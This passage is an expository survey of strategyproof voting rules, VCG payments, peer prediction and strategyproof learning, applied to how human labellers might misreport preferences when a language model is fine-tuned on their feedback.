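The result follows from this requirement. Consider a voter who values her top three options at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. She cares almost entirely about the total probability of her top three, so under a strategyproof rule she can't change that total by reordering options within the top three or within the rest. The same holds for her top two or top four. Therefore, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot can only move probability from one of them to the other. Gibbard then shows that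 the amount moved is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the voter's own ballot and one that depends only on how all the voters order the two swapped options. The first kind of part makes up the unilateral rules, and the second makes up the two-option rules.

Two-option rules can fail to choose an option that everyone ranks first. If the rule draws two of ten options at random, that option has only a 20% chance of being drawn, and it cannot win otherwise.

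A developer might therefore require unanimity, meaning that an option certainly wins if everyone ranks it first. With at least three options, this eliminates every two-option rule, because one of its two options would still win some of the time when everyone ranked a third option first. When everyone ranks x first, each rule in the mixture must pick x. A unilateral rule depends on only one ballot, so it must pick x whenever that voter ranks x first. Each remaining rule is therefore a dictatorship, and the mixture is a random dictatorship. If the mixture is also anonymous, every voter has the same chance of becoming the dictator. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with a version of this result under the slightly stronger assumption that an option has no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other option to it.

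Random dictatorship gives minorities influence in proportion to their size, so a group with 30% of the voters gets its way 30% of the time. But if the developer draws one voter and trains the whole model on that voter's preferences, a group with 1% of the voters has a 1% chance of controlling everything the model does. Drawing a new voter for each prompt would spread this risk across prompts, and a single model could imitate these draws because it already samples its responses.

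Even with a new draw for each prompt, random dictatorship ignores compromises. Suppose half the voters rank A first and B last, the other half rank B first and A last, and everyone ranks C second. Each person values their favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. The rule never picks C, so everyone's expected utility is 0.5, although C would give each of them 0.9 for certain. The loss grows as favourites become more varied. If 100 people each have a different favourite that is worthless to everyone else, each person's expected utility falls to 0.01.

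Gibbard uses a shared second choice of this kind to prove a further impossibility. With three or more options, the only strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery when another lottery would be better for everyone is dictatorship by one fixed voter. The random draw fails because its outcome depends only on first choices. If voters split 60:40 between A and B, C would be better for everyone if the larger group values it above 0.6 and the smaller group above 0.4.

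Adding a small amount of chance does not help much either. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, shows that a rule that leaves little to chance and satisfies a unanimity condition is either manipulable or dictatorial. If voters may report ties, some new strategyproof rules become possible, such as letting a second voter choose among the options that a fixed dictator likes equally. But Gibbard points out that on ballots without ties these rules must still behave like his mixtures. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, describes the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows as "either indecisive or unfair" and proposes a weaker requirement, which removes the incentive to lie only for voters whose utilities belong to a specified set.

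### Payments

Random dictatorship does not select option C because it does not account for how much people like it. Asking people how much they like each option would not be enough, since they could exaggerate. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG) makes exaggeration expensive. Each participant reports a value in money for every possible outcome, the rule picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others.

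Suppose group 1 values policy X at 5, while groups 2 and 3 value policy Y at 3 and 1. X wins by 5 to 4. Without group 1, the other two would have had Y, which is worth 4 to them, so group 1 pays 4 and has a net benefit of 1. Groups 2 and 3 did not change the result and pay nothing. If group 2 claims to value Y at 6, Y wins by 7 to 5. Without group 2, X would have won and the others would have received a total value of 5 instead of the 1 they get from Y. Group 2 must therefore pay 4 for a policy worth only 3 to it.

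If b_j(o) is the value that participant j reports for outcome o, and o* is the winning outcome, participant i pays

p_i = max over o of Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o) − Σ_{j≠i} b_j(o*).

The first term is the highest total reported value the others could get without participant i, so her report cannot affect it. Her net benefit is her true value for o* plus the others' reported value for o*, minus this fixed amount. If she reports honestly, the rule chooses the outcome that maximises this sum, so lying cannot make her better off.

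The VCG proof holds for any candidate space, even one where the choice on one issue limits the choices on others, provided that the developer can find the best candidate. Medians need a box, where each issue can be set independently. The VCG proof also assumes that money is worth the same to a participant whatever the outcome, and that each participant can put a price on every policy.

### Paying to fine-tune a shared model

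*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to a language model whose fine-tuning cost is shared by several groups, such as hospitals in one city or departments of one company. Each group reports its size and a reward model, scaled so that its scores are never negative and either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. A group's valuation of a trained model is the average score of the model's responses multiplied by the number of members. The provider looks for the model that maximizes the total valuation minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

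Without payments, groups have a reason to lie. Sun and colleagues prove that, whatever the others report, any group that likes some responses better than others but sees at least a little value in all of them can gain by understating the value of the response it likes least. A group that already scores its least favourite response at 0 has to lie in some other way. For this case, they give a condition under which a lie that benefits the group exists, and argue that this condition is very likely to hold.

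In a simple example, two groups of one person each score two responses, a and b, which the initial model produces equally often. Group 1 scores a at 1 and b at 0.5, and group 2 does the reverse. The penalty is half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both groups are honest, the model stays at 50:50. If group 1 instead reports a score of 0 for b, the trained model produces a 73% of the time, and group 1's true valuation rises from 0.75 to 0.87.

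The ordinary VCG formula does not work here because the penalty belongs to no group. Sun and colleagues adapt it by counting the penalty as part of the other groups' welfare. In the example, group 1 then pays 0.06 if it reports honestly and 0.23 if it lies. The lie raises its payment by 0.17 and its valuation by only 0.12.

They prove that, with this payment, each group does best by reporting both its reward model and its size honestly. An honest group never pays more than the trained model is worth to it, and no payment is negative. For many training rules, including those with the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, any other strategyproof payment differs from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If the scores the provider uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model, or 0.02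 per member when ε is 0.01. The payment formula does not extend to training goals that are not sums, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to find out how the model would have turned out without each group. Ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with checkpoints saved during the main run, which adds almost no computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider might then owe money to some groups.

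They also tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In one task, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In a second task, one group cared about the faithfulness of a summary and the other about its overall quality. To save computing time, the provider chose from a limited set of models, made by blending models trained for each goal alone. Group 1 either overstated its size or exaggerated how much its scores differed from the other group's. Both lies got it a model it valued more, but once it had to pay, honesty gave it the best result for every combination of group sizes that the paper reports. The theorem predicts this whenever the provider finds the best model in the set, so the experiment is more informative for showing that simple lies work on real reward models when there are no payments. The groups were simulated, so the experiment gives no evidence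 about whether people would understand the payments or respond to them.

### Objections to payment

The rule measures welfare by willingness to pay, which favours the rich. If 5 units of money are worth no more to group 1 than 2 units are to the other groups, policy X still wins, although Y would do more for people's welfare. The developer could count group 1's reports at 40% of their face value and adjust the payments to match, but would need to know how rich each group is without relying on the groups' own reports. Giving everyone the same number of tokens removes the advantage of wealth, but the proof assumes that participants value the tokens they keep. Someone who has no other use for tokens will bid all of them on the outcome they like better.

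Some people will also object that influence over a widely used AI system should not be for sale. This objection is weaker in Sun and colleagues' setting, where the groups are customers who have to divide a bill anyway, than when a developer wants to represent a whole population. Labellers usually expect payment for their work, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical. A developer could pay every labeller a fixed fee and deduct the VCG payment from it. The fee does not depend on anyone's report, so it leaves the incentives unchanged, but the developer has to fund it.

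Returning the money that the rule collects is also hard. In the first example, group 1 pays 4. If the developer splits this equally among the three groups, each gets 1.33. Group 2 could then raise its share to 1.63 by claiming that Y is worth 3.9 to it, because X would still win but group 1 would pay 4.9. To keep reports honest, each group's refund must depend only on what the other groups report. For example, the developer could give each group a third of what the rule would have collected without that group. Group 1 would get 0, group 2 would get 0.33 and group 3 would get 1, which returns only a third of the money.

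*Aggregation* lists collusion and fake identities among the weaknesses of VCG. In the same example, if groups 2 and 3 each claim that Y is worth 6 to them, Y wins by 12 to 5. Neither group pays anything, because Y would still win by 6 to 5 if either group were absent. Group 2 could get the same result alone by registering twice and claiming 6 each time. Checking identities is fairly easy for a provider serving a few hospitals, but it would be much harder for a platform with thousands of anonymous workers.

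### Paying for careful answers

VCG payments are designed for people who care about the outcome and want to steer it. Many labellers care little about the outcome, and the developer worries that they will click through the questions without reading them. Peer prediction schemes address this problem by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's, without needing to know which answers are correct.

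Rewarding people for plausible answers can backfire. *Aggregation* describes research by Jason Hartline and colleagues on students who grade each other's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every piece of work 80% could earn an accuracy score of 96%. Kong and Schoenebeck's 2019 scheme instead pays each person according to the mutual information between their answers and those of another randomly chosen participant, a measure of how much one set of answers helps to predict the other. Someone who always gives the same answer earns nothing, even if it often matches the other participant's.

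Suppose two labellers each choose the first response half the time and agree on 80% of their comparisons. The mutual information is 0.28 bits per comparison. If one of them starts answering half of the questions by tossing a coin, agreement falls to 65% and the mutual information to 0.07 bits. Labellers can never increase mutual information by discarding or scrambling what they know, and the proof that honesty is the best strategy under the scheme relies on this fact. However, a labeller who reverses every answer earns as much as an honest one, because the reversed answers are equally informative.

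The scheme needs either many questions per person, to estimate mutual information, or extra questions about what others will say. According to *Aggregation*, simpler checks, such as including some questions with known answers, are often more practical for RLHF. Peer prediction works better for judgments than for tastes. A labeller whose preferences have nothing in common with other people's earns nothing by reporting them honestly, so the scheme gives the least incentive to people whose views the developer could not have guessed from the rest of the sample. The proof also assumes that labellers care only about the payment. A labeller who wants the finished model to share her politics will lie if she cares more about that than about the money she would lose.

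## Proofs about learning from people who may misreport

Medians, lotteries and payments reward honesty when each person reports all the preference information the mechanism needs. A developer who trains a model on human feedback has only people's answers to a sample of questions and must infer the rest. The sample affects both how well the result suits the population and how much a person can gain by answering falsely.

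### Fitting a function to people's scores

*Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of a search company that pays people to score how well web pages answer a query. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover may give the car maker's site an unfairly low score so that pages about the cat move up. In the paper's model, each person has a score in mind for every possible input and cares about some inputs more than others. The developer draws inputs for each person according to how much that person cares about them, collects the scores, and fits a function from a given set. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the function with the smallest average error on the reported scores. Qiu's majority vote mechanism is the yes/no version of ERM.

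Whether people can gain by misreporting to ERM depends on how it measures error. Suppose the function must give every input the same score, and two people want scores of 2 and 0. If ERM minimises the squared error, it returns the mean, which is 1. The first person can report 4 instead, and ERM then returns 2, the score she wants. If ERM minimises the absolute error, it returns a median, which she can't move in her favour.

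Dekel and colleagues prove that the absolute error works far beyond this simple case. Suppose that each person cares about a single input, the one the developer asks her about, and that the set of functions is convex (it contains every weighted average of any two of its members). ERM with the absolute error and a suitable tie-breaking rule is then group strategyproof, meaning that if some people lie together and this changes the fitted function, at least one of them ends up worse off. This is because each answer pulls the function towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. Someone who finds the function too high at her input therefore can't pull it down harder by giving a lower answer.

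Under squared error, a report pulls harder on the fitted function the farther it lies from it, so exaggeration works. Dekel and colleagues show that under a broad class of error measures that grow ever more steeply, somebody can gain by lying for some set of true scores, unless the functions can match every combination of scores at the sampled inputs. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) extends the positive result to absolute errors with unequal weights and to fits with a convex penalty, the usual way to discourage extreme functions.

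Many methods in use are not strategyproof. Hossain and Shah study what happens when developers use them anyway, focusing on a class of linear regression methods that includes squared-error regression. If people can falsify their answers only within limits, there is exactly one outcome at which nobody can gain by changing their own answer. In the example, honest reports give an outcome of 1. If scores must lie between 0 and 10, the first person reports 4, the second can go no lower than 0, and the outcome is 2. If scores may lie between −10 and 10, they report 10 and −10, and the outcome is 0. The outcome therefore depends on the permitted range as well as on what people want.

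Even with absolute error, a person who cares about several inputs can gain by lying. Suppose one person wants scores of 1, 1 and 0 on three inputs, another wants 0 and 0 on two more, and the function must again be constant. The median of the five scores is 0. If the first person reports 1, 1 and 1, the median becomes 1 and her total error falls from 2 to 1. For some simple sets of functions, Dekel and colleagues give a mechanism without payments that keeps the gain from lying small and the total error within three times the best possible. They prove that no such mechanism can guarantee a factor lower than three, and give strong evidence that no such mechanism exists for richer sets of functions.

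Qiu's respondents are in this harder position because each answers a single question but cares about the outcome on all of them. The single-input theorem therefore does not rule out the lies about tied issues described earlier.

### Choosing a yes/no classifier

Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, use the example with five scores, with 1 meaning "yes" and 0 meaning "no", to show that ERM is not strategyproof for yes/no answers. In their model, people label inputs "yes" or "no", and each person wants a classifier that agrees with as many of their own labels as possible, while the developer wants the fewest errors overall.

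When the only candidates are "yes to everything" and "no to everything", Meir and colleagues repair ERM with projected majority. This mechanism counts all of each person's labels towards the candidate that person prefers, then picks the candidate with the larger total. In the example, all three of the first person's labels count towards "yes", so "yes" wins three to two. Lying can't help a person, because it can only move their labels to the candidate they like less.

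This mechanism can make up to three times as many errors as the best candidate. Suppose half of all the labels come from people who each say "yes" slightly more often than "no", and the other half come from people who always say "no". Then "yes" can win even though it is wrong on about three quarters of the labels, while "no" is wrong on only about a quarter.

No strategyproof mechanism without chance has a better ratio. The proof compares cases like these, in which two people label 21 inputs each:

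| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 21 yes, 0 no | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Case B | 21 yes, 0 no | 0 yes, 21 no |
| Case C | 11 yes, 10 no | 0 yes, 21 no |

Person 2 prefers "no" in every case. If cases A and B had different outcomes, person 2 could change the "yes" to "no" by submitting the labels from the other case. The same argument applies to person 1 in cases B and C, so a strategyproof mechanism must return the same candidate in all three. If it returns "yes", it makes 31 errors in case C, where "no" would make 11. If it returns "no", it makes 31 errors in case A, where "yes" would make 11. With more inputs per person, the ratio of these error counts approaches 3.

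Randomization reduces the ratio to 2. Meir and colleagues count the labels belonging to each candidate's supporters and draw a candidate with probability proportional to the square of its total. In the worst case for projected majority, this gives each candidate a 50% chance, so the expected error rate is 50% instead of 75%. They also prove that no strategyproof mechanism has a ratio below 2.

For larger candidate spaces, they assume that everyone labels the same inputs and weights them equally, as when a company's managers each sort the last 1,000 emails sent to all employees into work and spam. Under this assumption, the worst-case ratio of errors to the minimum possible grows at least in proportion to the number of people for any deterministic strategyproof mechanism. Random dictatorship draws one of n people at random and returns the candidate that best fits that person's labels. Its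 expected number of errors is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum, whatever the candidate space. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* shows that no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a lower ratio.

The bound follows from counting disagreements. Let c be the best candidate overall, and let Ann be the person drawn. Ann's favourite candidate disagrees with her labels no more than c does, so it differs from c on at most twice as many inputs as her labels do. On anyone else's labels, Ann's candidate therefore makes at most as many errors as c does, plus twice the errors c makes on Ann's labels. Averaging over everyone who might be drawn gives a bound of about three times c's errors. If each person's labels fit some candidate exactly, Ann's candidate differs from c only where her labels do, and the ratio is 2 − 2/n.

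This better ratio applies to rankings. If the inputs are pairs of options and the candidates are rankings, the candidate with the fewest errors is the Kemeny ranking. A randomly drawn ballot therefore has, on average, less than twice as many disagreements with the ballots as the Kemeny ranking does. In the earlier election with 23 voters, a random ballot has 33.2 disagreements on average, and the Kemeny ranking has 30. Lederer's impossibility theorems rule out comparable rules that don't use chance, but a developer who accepts a random draw can get honest rankings with a modest average increase in disagreements.

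The guarantee is useful only when people broadly agree. In the example of medical and legal answers, the best candidate disagrees with people 35% of the time, so a limit of three times that, 105%, rules nothing out. The actual loss there is smaller, because a random draw would choose "detailed on both" 40% of the time. The expected population utility is then 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the best candidate and 0.35 when people lie to the majority vote mechanism. If people care about different inputs, even the weak guarantee can fail. An earlier paper by Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2010) proves that, without assumptions about the inputs, no strategyproof mechanism has a constant ratio for two common kinds of classifier, linear separators and conjunctions of yes/no conditions.

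### From the sample to the population

Sampling creates a new reason to lie. Suppose that a woman would say "yes" to 60% of all possible inputs, and the developer asks her about five of them. If she answers honestly, there is a 32% chance that she will say "no" to most of the five, and projected majority would then count her as a supporter of "no". She would do better to falsely label some of the inputs "yes". With 101 inputs, the chance falls to about 2%.

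For this reason, Meir and colleagues consider exact strategyproofness virtually impossible when the inputs are a random sample. They instead assume either that people don't lie to gain less than some small amount ε, or that people give whatever answer is best for them regardless of what others do, if the sample gives them such an answer. Under either assumption, their randomised mechanisms have a bounded expected error on the population, given enough samples. The woman's example illustrates why the second assumption can be enough, since her lie makes the mechanism count her towards the candidate she really prefers.

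Guarantees on a sample carry over approximately to the population if the sample is large enough that, for each person, every candidate's error on it is within ε of its true error. A lie that gains nothing on the sample can then reduce the liar's true error by at most 2ε, for the same reason that Qiu's bound contains 2ε. If people ignore gains that small, a mechanism with at most three times the minimum error on the sample has at most three times the minimum error on the population, plus 4ε. Dekel and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for VCG payments and any error measure. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying, and both ε and δ shrink as the training set grows.

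However, this reasoning requires a large sample from each person, whereas Qiu's theorem needs only a large total sample. For a candidate space of VC dimension 10, the formula from the UBC notes gives 332,000 answers per person to limit the gain from lying to 0.10. With only two opposite candidates, about 740 answers per person limit the gain to 0.10 with 95% confidence, but the developer could more easily ask each person which candidate they prefer.

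### How one labeller can mislead a reward model

Kleine Buening and colleagues study these questions in RLHF. In their model, k labellers each make n comparisons between responses. A labeller's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its d numerical features, such as length or level of detail, and each labeller has their own weights. The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately and wants the policy with the highest average reward. Ordinary RLHF instead pools the comparisons into one reward model, which changes the labellers' incentives.

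Honest labellers choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so their answers are partly random. A lying labeller answers as if she had different weights. A method is strategyproof in this model if each labeller maximises her expected reward, averaged over the randomness in her own answers, by answering from her true weights, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty before the answers are drawn because a labeller who saw an unlucky set of answers might change some of them to correct for chance, as the woman with five inputs would, and they do not want to count this as manipulation.

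Existing methods fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare, by Zhong and others, estimates each labeller's weights cautiously and picks the policy with the highest total reward. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about feature 1 and labeller 2 only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). If both labellers are honest, the method picks a, which has a total reward of 1, compared with ¾ for b. If labeller 1 falsely reports a weight of −1 on feature 2, the reported total for a falls to ½ and the method picks b, which raises labeller 1's true reward from ½ to ¾. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to make the worst-off labeller as well off as possible.

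The damage can be far greater than the liar's gain. Suppose there are eleven labellers and weights can be at most 10. Ten labellers give feature 1 a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. The eleventh gives a weight of 1 to feature 2 only. Nobody cares about feature 3, which might be the number of bullet points. The responses are as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
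| Response a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

Response a has a true total reward of 9.999, and response b has 0.01. If the eleventh labeller claims to give feature 3 a weight of 10 and the other features no weight, the reported total for b becomes 9.9995, so the method picks b. The eleventh labeller gains 0.01 by lying, and the other ten lose almost all of their reward.

She can send this signal just by being very consistent. When two responses differ by 1 in the relevant feature, the ten honest labellers choose the one they like better 73% of the time. The liar chooses the one with more of feature 3 almost every time, and under the Bradley-Terry model this consistency implies a strong preference. The example follows the construction in the paper, and it also depends on the honest labellers having mild preferences. If each of them used the full weight of 10, one liar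 could not outvote them.

### Why honesty can cost most of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves only 1/k of the best possible social welfare. They first turn an election into a training problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, so a labeller can value the responses in any way. Each labeller values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule.

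For methods without chance, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities: the rule is a dictatorship, or at most two options can ever win. A dictatorship may achieve a total of only about 1 when about k was available. This happens if the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite and the others rank the dictator's favourite last. If at most two options can ever win, the total may be close to 0, because everyone may agree on two other options.

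In the appendix, Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof to methods that use chance. They suppose that every labeller has a different favourite but the same second choice. They treat every strategyproof rule as a random mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed options. Dictatorships never pick the shared second choice. A two-option rule can pick it only if it is one of the two, and with enough possible second choices there is always one that such rules almost never pick. The expected total is therefore close to 1 out of a possible k.

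This argument has a gap because Gibbard's theorem on chance also allows other rules that depend on only one ballot. One such rule draws a labeller and then picks their first or second choice with equal probability. It gives nobody a reason to lie, and with ten labellers it achieves 55% of the best welfare in the example, not 10%. Changing the example recovers the bound for rules of this kind. If each labeller has many private favourites, all worth nearly 1, and ranks the shared option below them, a rule that draws by rank will seldom pick the shared option. So the conclusion holds for these rules too, although the published proof does not cover them.

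The bound of 1/k is also exact if nobody values any policy below zero. Under random dictatorship, each labeller has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite policy, which is worth at least as much to them as the policy with the highest total value. The expected total value is therefore at least 1/k of the maximum.

This seems to conflict with the finding that random dictatorship makes at most three times the minimum number of errors because the two results rest on different assumptions about what people may prefer. Meir and colleagues assume that everyone gives every input equal weight. If a compromise disagrees with two people on 1% of inputs each, those people disagree with each other on at most 2%, so neither person's favourite can be worthless to the other. The model of Kleine Buening and colleagues allows one person's favourite to be worthless to another. A developer can therefore hope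 for the threefold bound only if they expect labellers to differ in degree rather than to want entirely different things.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To escape the 1/k bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use a median. The name of their method refers to maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), the weights that make a labeller's recorded choices as probable as possible. The method has five steps:

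1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate of each labeller's weights.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set whose radius is proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), so that all the reported weights probably lie inside their sets.
3. Pick one point from every set and take the median weight for each feature. Collect the medians from all possible picks.
4. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these medians.
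5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The restriction is the hyperrectangle assumption, mentioned earlier, that the average features of the available policies fill a box. The best policy can then set each feature separately. With perfect estimates, it sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if negative. The method thus reduces to a separate majority vote on whether each feature should be high or low, which is exactly strategyproof.

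Many real features limit one another, so their possible combinations do not fill a box. Labellers can then again gain by misreporting their preference on one feature to influence another, as in the earlier example of the ten-sentence response.

With a finite number of comparisons, estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, and a labeller may gain by exaggerating to guard against this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain for labeller i is at most

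constant · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

The coefficient κ_i measures how well the labeller's comparisons cover all possible policies. It is large if some policy relies on a feature that hardly varies in the comparisons. It depends on the questions, not the answers, so the labeller can't influence it, but the developer can reduce it by choosing varied questions. The usual guarantees for learning from fixed data require good coverage only of the best policy, but here the questions must cover every policy because a lie might lead to any of them.

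The second bound concerns welfare. If everyone is honest, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

constant · √(d · log(k/δ)/k) + constant · C · k · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where C measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if labellers instead use any strategy that is never worse for them than another. Such strategies may exaggerate weights but keep their signs, and this does no harm to the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend both bounds to tasks with several steps, in which labellers compare whole sequences of actions. They support the method with proofs rather than experiments.

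### When the median differs from the average

The first term in the welfare bound comes from using a median when the goal is the highest average. According to the proof, the median and the average of the labellers' weights converge as the number of labellers grows, provided extreme weights are rare. This is reasonable if weights are spread symmetrically around their average, as in a bell curve, but not true in general.

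The earlier example of three people voting on three features becomes a counterexample if each person represents a third of the population and each feature can range from 0 to 1. The median weight of every feature is 1, so the method sets all of them to 1 and everyone again gets −1. The average weight of every feature is −1/3, and setting all of them to 0 would give everyone 0. Adding labellers from the same population changes neither the median nor the average.

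The method is therefore guaranteed to approach the best policy only under a further assumption, such as symmetry, that rules out a small majority with weak preferences opposing a minority with strong ones. The incentive to be honest does not depend on this assumption. In the counterexample, labellers still have little reason to lie, but the method chooses a bad policy from their honest answers.

### How many comparisons the method needs

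The second term of the welfare bound grows with the number of labellers. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and coverage, it is k√(d/n), so n must grow in proportion to d·k² to keep it fixed. The table shows what this means for ten features if the second term is to equal 1:

| Labellers | First term, √(d/k) | Comparisons per labeller | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
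| 100 | 0.32 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 10 million | 10 billion |

At one comparison a minute, 100,000 comparisons would take a labeller 208 eight-hour days. Reducing the second term from 1 to 0.1 would require a hundred times as many comparisons. A developer with a fixed total budget of comparisons faces a trade-off, because adding labellers reduces the first term but leaves fewer comparisons for each labeller. With a million comparisons in total, the two terms are equal at about 32 labellers, when each is about 0.56. Halving both would take 256 times as many comparisons.

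The factor k may come from the way the theorem is proved rather than from the method itself. The proof replaces the labellers' true weights with estimates one at a time and adds up the k resulting errors. But if every labeller's estimate for a feature is off by at most some amount, the median is off by at most that amount too, however many labellers there are. When each labeller's comparisons cover all the features well, this suggests a bound that grows with the number of features rather than with k. Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a lower bound that applies to every method and is proportional to √(d/n), with no factor of k. The figures in the table are therefore what the theorem guarantees, and the method may well need far less.

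### Weighting labellers by their record

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a single round of data collection. Developers may instead collect feedback in repeated rounds, for instance every week, and can give more influence to labellers whose earlier answers turned out well. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose such a scheme. In each round, every labeller reports, for each pair of responses, the probability that the first is better. The developer trains on the weighted average of these reports, releases the model, and observes which response customers actually prefer. It then multiplies each labeller's weight by

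1 − α · (average squared error of the labeller's reports),

where α sets how severely the scheme punishes errors.

A labeller minimises her expected squared error by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, her expected error is 0.30 and her weight falls faster. Hao and Duan assume that labellers want to maximise their total weight over all rounds, and prove that honesty is then the best strategy.

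They prove that, over T rounds with N labellers, the scheme's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate labeller by at most 3√(T · ln N / 2), so the average excess per round tends to zero. They also construct a case, with one labeller who is always right and others who are mostly wrong, in which the average excess does not tend to zero for a plain average of the reports.

The bound takes a long time to become useful. With 100 labellers, it allows an average excess of 0.46 after 100 rounds. A developer who ignored the labellers and always predicted 50% would have a squared error of only 0.25. The bound falls below this level after 332 rounds, or more than six years of weekly updates. Progress was faster in Hao and Duan's simulations, where the weights moved towards the more accurate of five labellers within 100 rounds. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, but the simulations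 used randomly generated preferences for both labellers and customers, so they test the scheme's arithmetic and not how people behave.

Hao and Duan also find that the median is not truthful in their setting. The classical result that it is truthful assumes people want the outcome to be close to their own ideal, but Hao and Duan's labellers want to be the person whose report the developer uses. A labeller who expects everyone else to report 0.4 will therefore report 0.4 too, whatever she thinks.

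The proof of honesty depends on the strong assumption that each labeller regards her own preference as the probability that customers will agree. Suppose a labeller strongly prefers the first response, at 0.9, but knows that only 30% of customers prefer it. Reporting 0.9 gives her an expected squared error of 0.57, while reporting 0.3 gives her 0.21. The scheme therefore rewards her for predicting customers' choices, not for stating her own view. It suits a developer who wants good forecasts of what customers will choose. It is less suitable for representing a population, because people with minority tastes lose influence if they report them honestly.

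Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labellers care about what the final model does, not about their weight. A labeller who wants influence should also care about her share of the total weight, because the developer divides by the total. The proof counts only her own weight.

Some researchers now train neural networks to act as the mechanism. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews networks that learn auction rules from data. Training searches for the false bid that would gain a bidder the most and penalizes the network for that gain. The search can miss the most profitable lie, so a network may appear incentive compatible in training but fail against a stronger search. The paper lists incentive guarantees and resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

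## Whether ordinary training on human feedback rewards honesty

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, without using a median, dictator or payment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, conclude that labellers then have a reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled training becomes strategyproof when labellers make no random errors. Both results can hold because they assume different things about how the finished model uses its scores.

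### Why the reward model follows the Borda count

As explained earlier, a reward model that can give each response any score ranks responses by Borda count, because at the best fit each response's predicted rate of winning equals its actual rate. Let p(a, c) be the share of labellers who prefer a to c, and write σ(t) for the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing a response that scores t higher. If labellers compare every pair of responses equally often, the condition for each response a is:

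Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), with both sums over all other responses c.

The right side is a's Borda count divided by the number of labellers. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament rankings. An and Du point out that developers end up using the Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result on artificial data in which each option is a number a between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth a to everyone, while one above 0.8 is in effect worth 2a to half the labellers and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still a. The option 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than 0.79, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons, while 0.79 wins 89%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

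They argue that labellers can have a reason to answer comparisons falsely, because voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward a false ballot. In the earlier example, two labellers rank four responses b, a, c, d, and Ana ranks them a, b, c, d. If she falsely claims to prefer c and d to b, then a overtakes b in the reward scores. Whether she benefits depends on how the model uses those scores.

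### Measuring what a model does to people

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two given responses to a prompt. Each such choice is a query. A labeller's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and the model scores responses with weights of its own. Let α be the difference in features between the first response and the second, θ_n the labeller's weights and θ the model's. The model picks the first response with probability σ(α·θ), where α·θ is the gap between the two scores. The labeller's average welfare, compared with a model that tosses a coin, is

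U_n = average over queries of (α·θ_n) × (σ(α·θ) − ½).

Since θ_n is the same for every query, it can come out of the average. What remains is the model's impact vector,

ψ = average over queries of α × (σ(α·θ) − ½),

and the labeller's welfare is simply θ_n·ψ.

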